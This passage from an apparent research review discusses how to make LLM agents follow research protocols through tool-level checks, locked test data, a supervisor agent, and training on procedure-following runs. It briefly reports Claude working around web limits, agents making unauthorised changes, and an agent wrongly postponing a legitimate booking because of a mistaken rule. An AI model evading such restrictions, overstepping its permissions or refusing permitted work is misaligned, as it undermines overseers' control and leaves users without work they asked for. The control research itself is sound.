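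The location of the check also matters. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) describes a controller that moved an agent through fixed phases but failed to prevent unauthorised changes. The researchers replaced the phases with one rule at the tool, which rejected any change made before a successful verification. No unauthorised changes occurred in 96 runs. The controller had to infer which phase the agent was in, while the tool only had to check the action.

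In the five-seed protocol, the harness can keep the test data locked until a plan file exists, so the agent can't open the data early even if compaction has removed the rule from its context. The lock also has to cover any copies of the data, because Claude has worked around web limits. A plan file containing one vague sentence would still open the lock. A program can check for certain headings but not whether the plan is specific enough to restrict the analysis.

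Required steps are harder to enforce during a run than prohibitions. Elkoussy and Perez used their AgentLTL formulas to block tool calls as well as to score finished runs. The program can check every tool call against "no test data before the plan". But it can't find a violation of "run five seeds" while the agent is still working, because the agent may still run the missing ones. The harness should check that rule at the end, when it can refuse to accept the paper until five logs exist.

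How the program responds to a violation also affects compliance. When it blocked a call and warned the agent, which could override the block by repeating the call, compliance improved for five of seven models and fell slightly for the other two, both strong models. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations of the same rule, was the worst of the three settings for four of the seven models because it gave them no chance to recover.

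A mistaken rule can also stop work that should go ahead. In an example from *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the software wrongly recorded that a project had to be closed before anyone could book a delivery. When the user asked for the booking, the agent followed the rule and put it off.

Some research systems already let a model propose ideas freely and then apply fixed checks to them. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes one for developing financial strategies. A language model proposes and repairs candidate strategies, and checks outside the model determine which ones advance. The model may attempt repairs only through an authorised route, which prevents it from changing the task unnoticed until a candidate passes.

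### A second agent as supervisor

An agent might be able to tell when another agent has given up on an idea too soon, which fixed checks can't do. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, added a supervisor to Station, an environment where six agents choose research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent gets one turn per tick.

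Each agent has to submit a research proposal and commit to it for at least 60 ticks. The supervisor is a GPT-5.5 agent that is no longer allowed to run experiments or publish. It meets most agents every ten ticks and has instructions to reject almost every request to change direction early. It is not allowed to suggest directions of its own.

Du and Chung removed the supervisor and *Meta Reflection* together, so their results don't isolate the supervisor's effect. *Meta Reflection* is a routine in which each agent pauses every 50 ticks to criticise its work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. The agents had to rediscover the findings of a paper about planning in a game-playing AI. They recovered 75.8% of the findings with both mechanisms and 57.9% with neither, averaged over three runs each. The average research project lasted 67.0 ticks with both mechanisms and 55.5 with neither. The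 shorter projects fit the idea that the supervisor kept agents to their proposals, but neither figure measures how often agents broke their commitments.

Persistence helps only if the direction is worth pursuing. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings and gave three-quarters of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. The supervisor is instructed to approve most first proposals, so it may have kept agents on weak ideas for a fifth of the run.

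The arrangement takes up one researcher out of six, plus the tokens for regular meetings. The supervisor is also a language model with a long written protocol, and it may fail to follow it, as other agents do. *PolicyGuide* uses a narrower form of supervision, in which a separate verifier tracks the workflow and tells the agent which steps it has not yet completed.

Station's supervisor would need different instructions for the five-seed protocol, because it stops agents from abandoning an approach, and the agent in the Personas run settled on one too early. The supervisor could read the logs of all three attempts and stop the agent from choosing one until it had made a serious effort at each. A model could judge whether an effort was serious, which a fixed program can't, but its verdict would need checking too.

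### Training models to follow procedures

Training changes the model without adding restrictions on what the agent can do. The obvious method, having the model imitate the agent's successful runs with skills, also teaches it to ignore procedures, because some of those runs succeeded by trial and error without following the skill.

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCoach*, therefore filtered the runs before training two small Qwen3.5 models. They scored each run on whether the agent chose the right skill, carried out the key steps, followed the required order and made the final checks. An agent earned credit for a step only if the record of the run contained evidence of it. The researchers kept runs that succeeded and scored at least 95%. The table gives the percentage of new tasks that the models completed after each kind of training.

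| Training data | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 8 | 14 |
| All successful runs | 6 | 18 |
| Successful runs that followed the skill | 24 | 32 |
| The same filter without the criterion for key steps | 10 | 16 |

Dropping the criterion for key steps removed nearly all of the gain, which suggests that the models learned something from seeing whole procedures carried out. But the gain was in success rates, and the study doesn't report whether the trained models followed skills more closely. The researchers also selected tasks that agents could rarely complete without the skill, so training on adherence should help less where the skill is less needed.

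Elkoussy and Perez trained the small model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning and measured its adherence. Half of the reward was for complying with the AgentLTL formulas, and the rest was for correct answers and closeness to a reference run. On types of procedure absent from the training data, compliance rose by 17.5 points and accuracy by 38. This is direct evidence that training can improve adherence, but the procedures used in training were artificial and took only three to seven tool calls.

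Training requires access to the model's weights, a supply of scored runs and computing power, so it is mostly an option for developers. It might make an agent more likely to run all five seeds on a project where nobody has written a check. It can't guarantee this in any particular run, so the researcher would still need to look at the logs.

### How much judgement strict control removes

People use an agent instead of a script because research takes judgement. Strict control can stop the agent from departing from the method, but it can also stop it from using that judgement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, says enforced workflows give up flexibility for reliability.

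One warehouse procedure in SOP-Bench included a faulty tool that decided whether a package's barcode matched by checking whether the order number was even. The tool was wrong in 41% of cases. When DeepSeek V3.2 received the procedure one step at a time, it used the tool as instructed and gave the right final answer in 45% of runs. When it had the whole procedure in its prompt, it took the value from the input data instead and was right in 57%. Strict adherence lowered the score, but it also produced the step records that led the researchers to the fault, which was not apparent from the higher score.

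The usual reply is that only some steps need judgement. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that code should run the workflow and call the model only at the few points that need reasoning, such as writing a summary or deciding whether a check has passed. The table divides the five-seed protocol into steps for code and steps for the model.

| Requirement | What a program can enforce | What still takes judgement |
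|---|---|---|
| Explore three approaches before choosing | Logs from three approaches exist before the agent can continue | Whether each was a serious attempt |
| Write the plan before looking at the test data | The data stay locked until a plan file exists | Whether the plan is specific enough |
| Run five seeds per experiment | A script launches five different seeds | What to do if one run crashes |
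| Report every deviation | The paper lists every departure that the harness logged | Departures that nobody wrote a check for |

Enforcing the items in the middle column would leave the agent nearly all the decisions a researcher wants it to make. The agent's judgment is most useful for the items in the right-hand column, where the protocol remains advice.

The reply is weaker when the need for judgement appears only during the work, as with the duplicated data files. A program that requires the agent to analyse every file should let it request an exception and state the reason. The harness can record whether the agent had already seen the results when it made the request.

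Someone then has to decide on the request, which is a problem if the agent is working overnight. One solution is to let the agent complete the planned analysis and run its alternative separately, labeled as exploratory. This takes extra computing time, but the researcher gets both the planned result and the agent's objection to it. It works only for changes that can be undone, so the agent would still need a person's approval to open the test data early.
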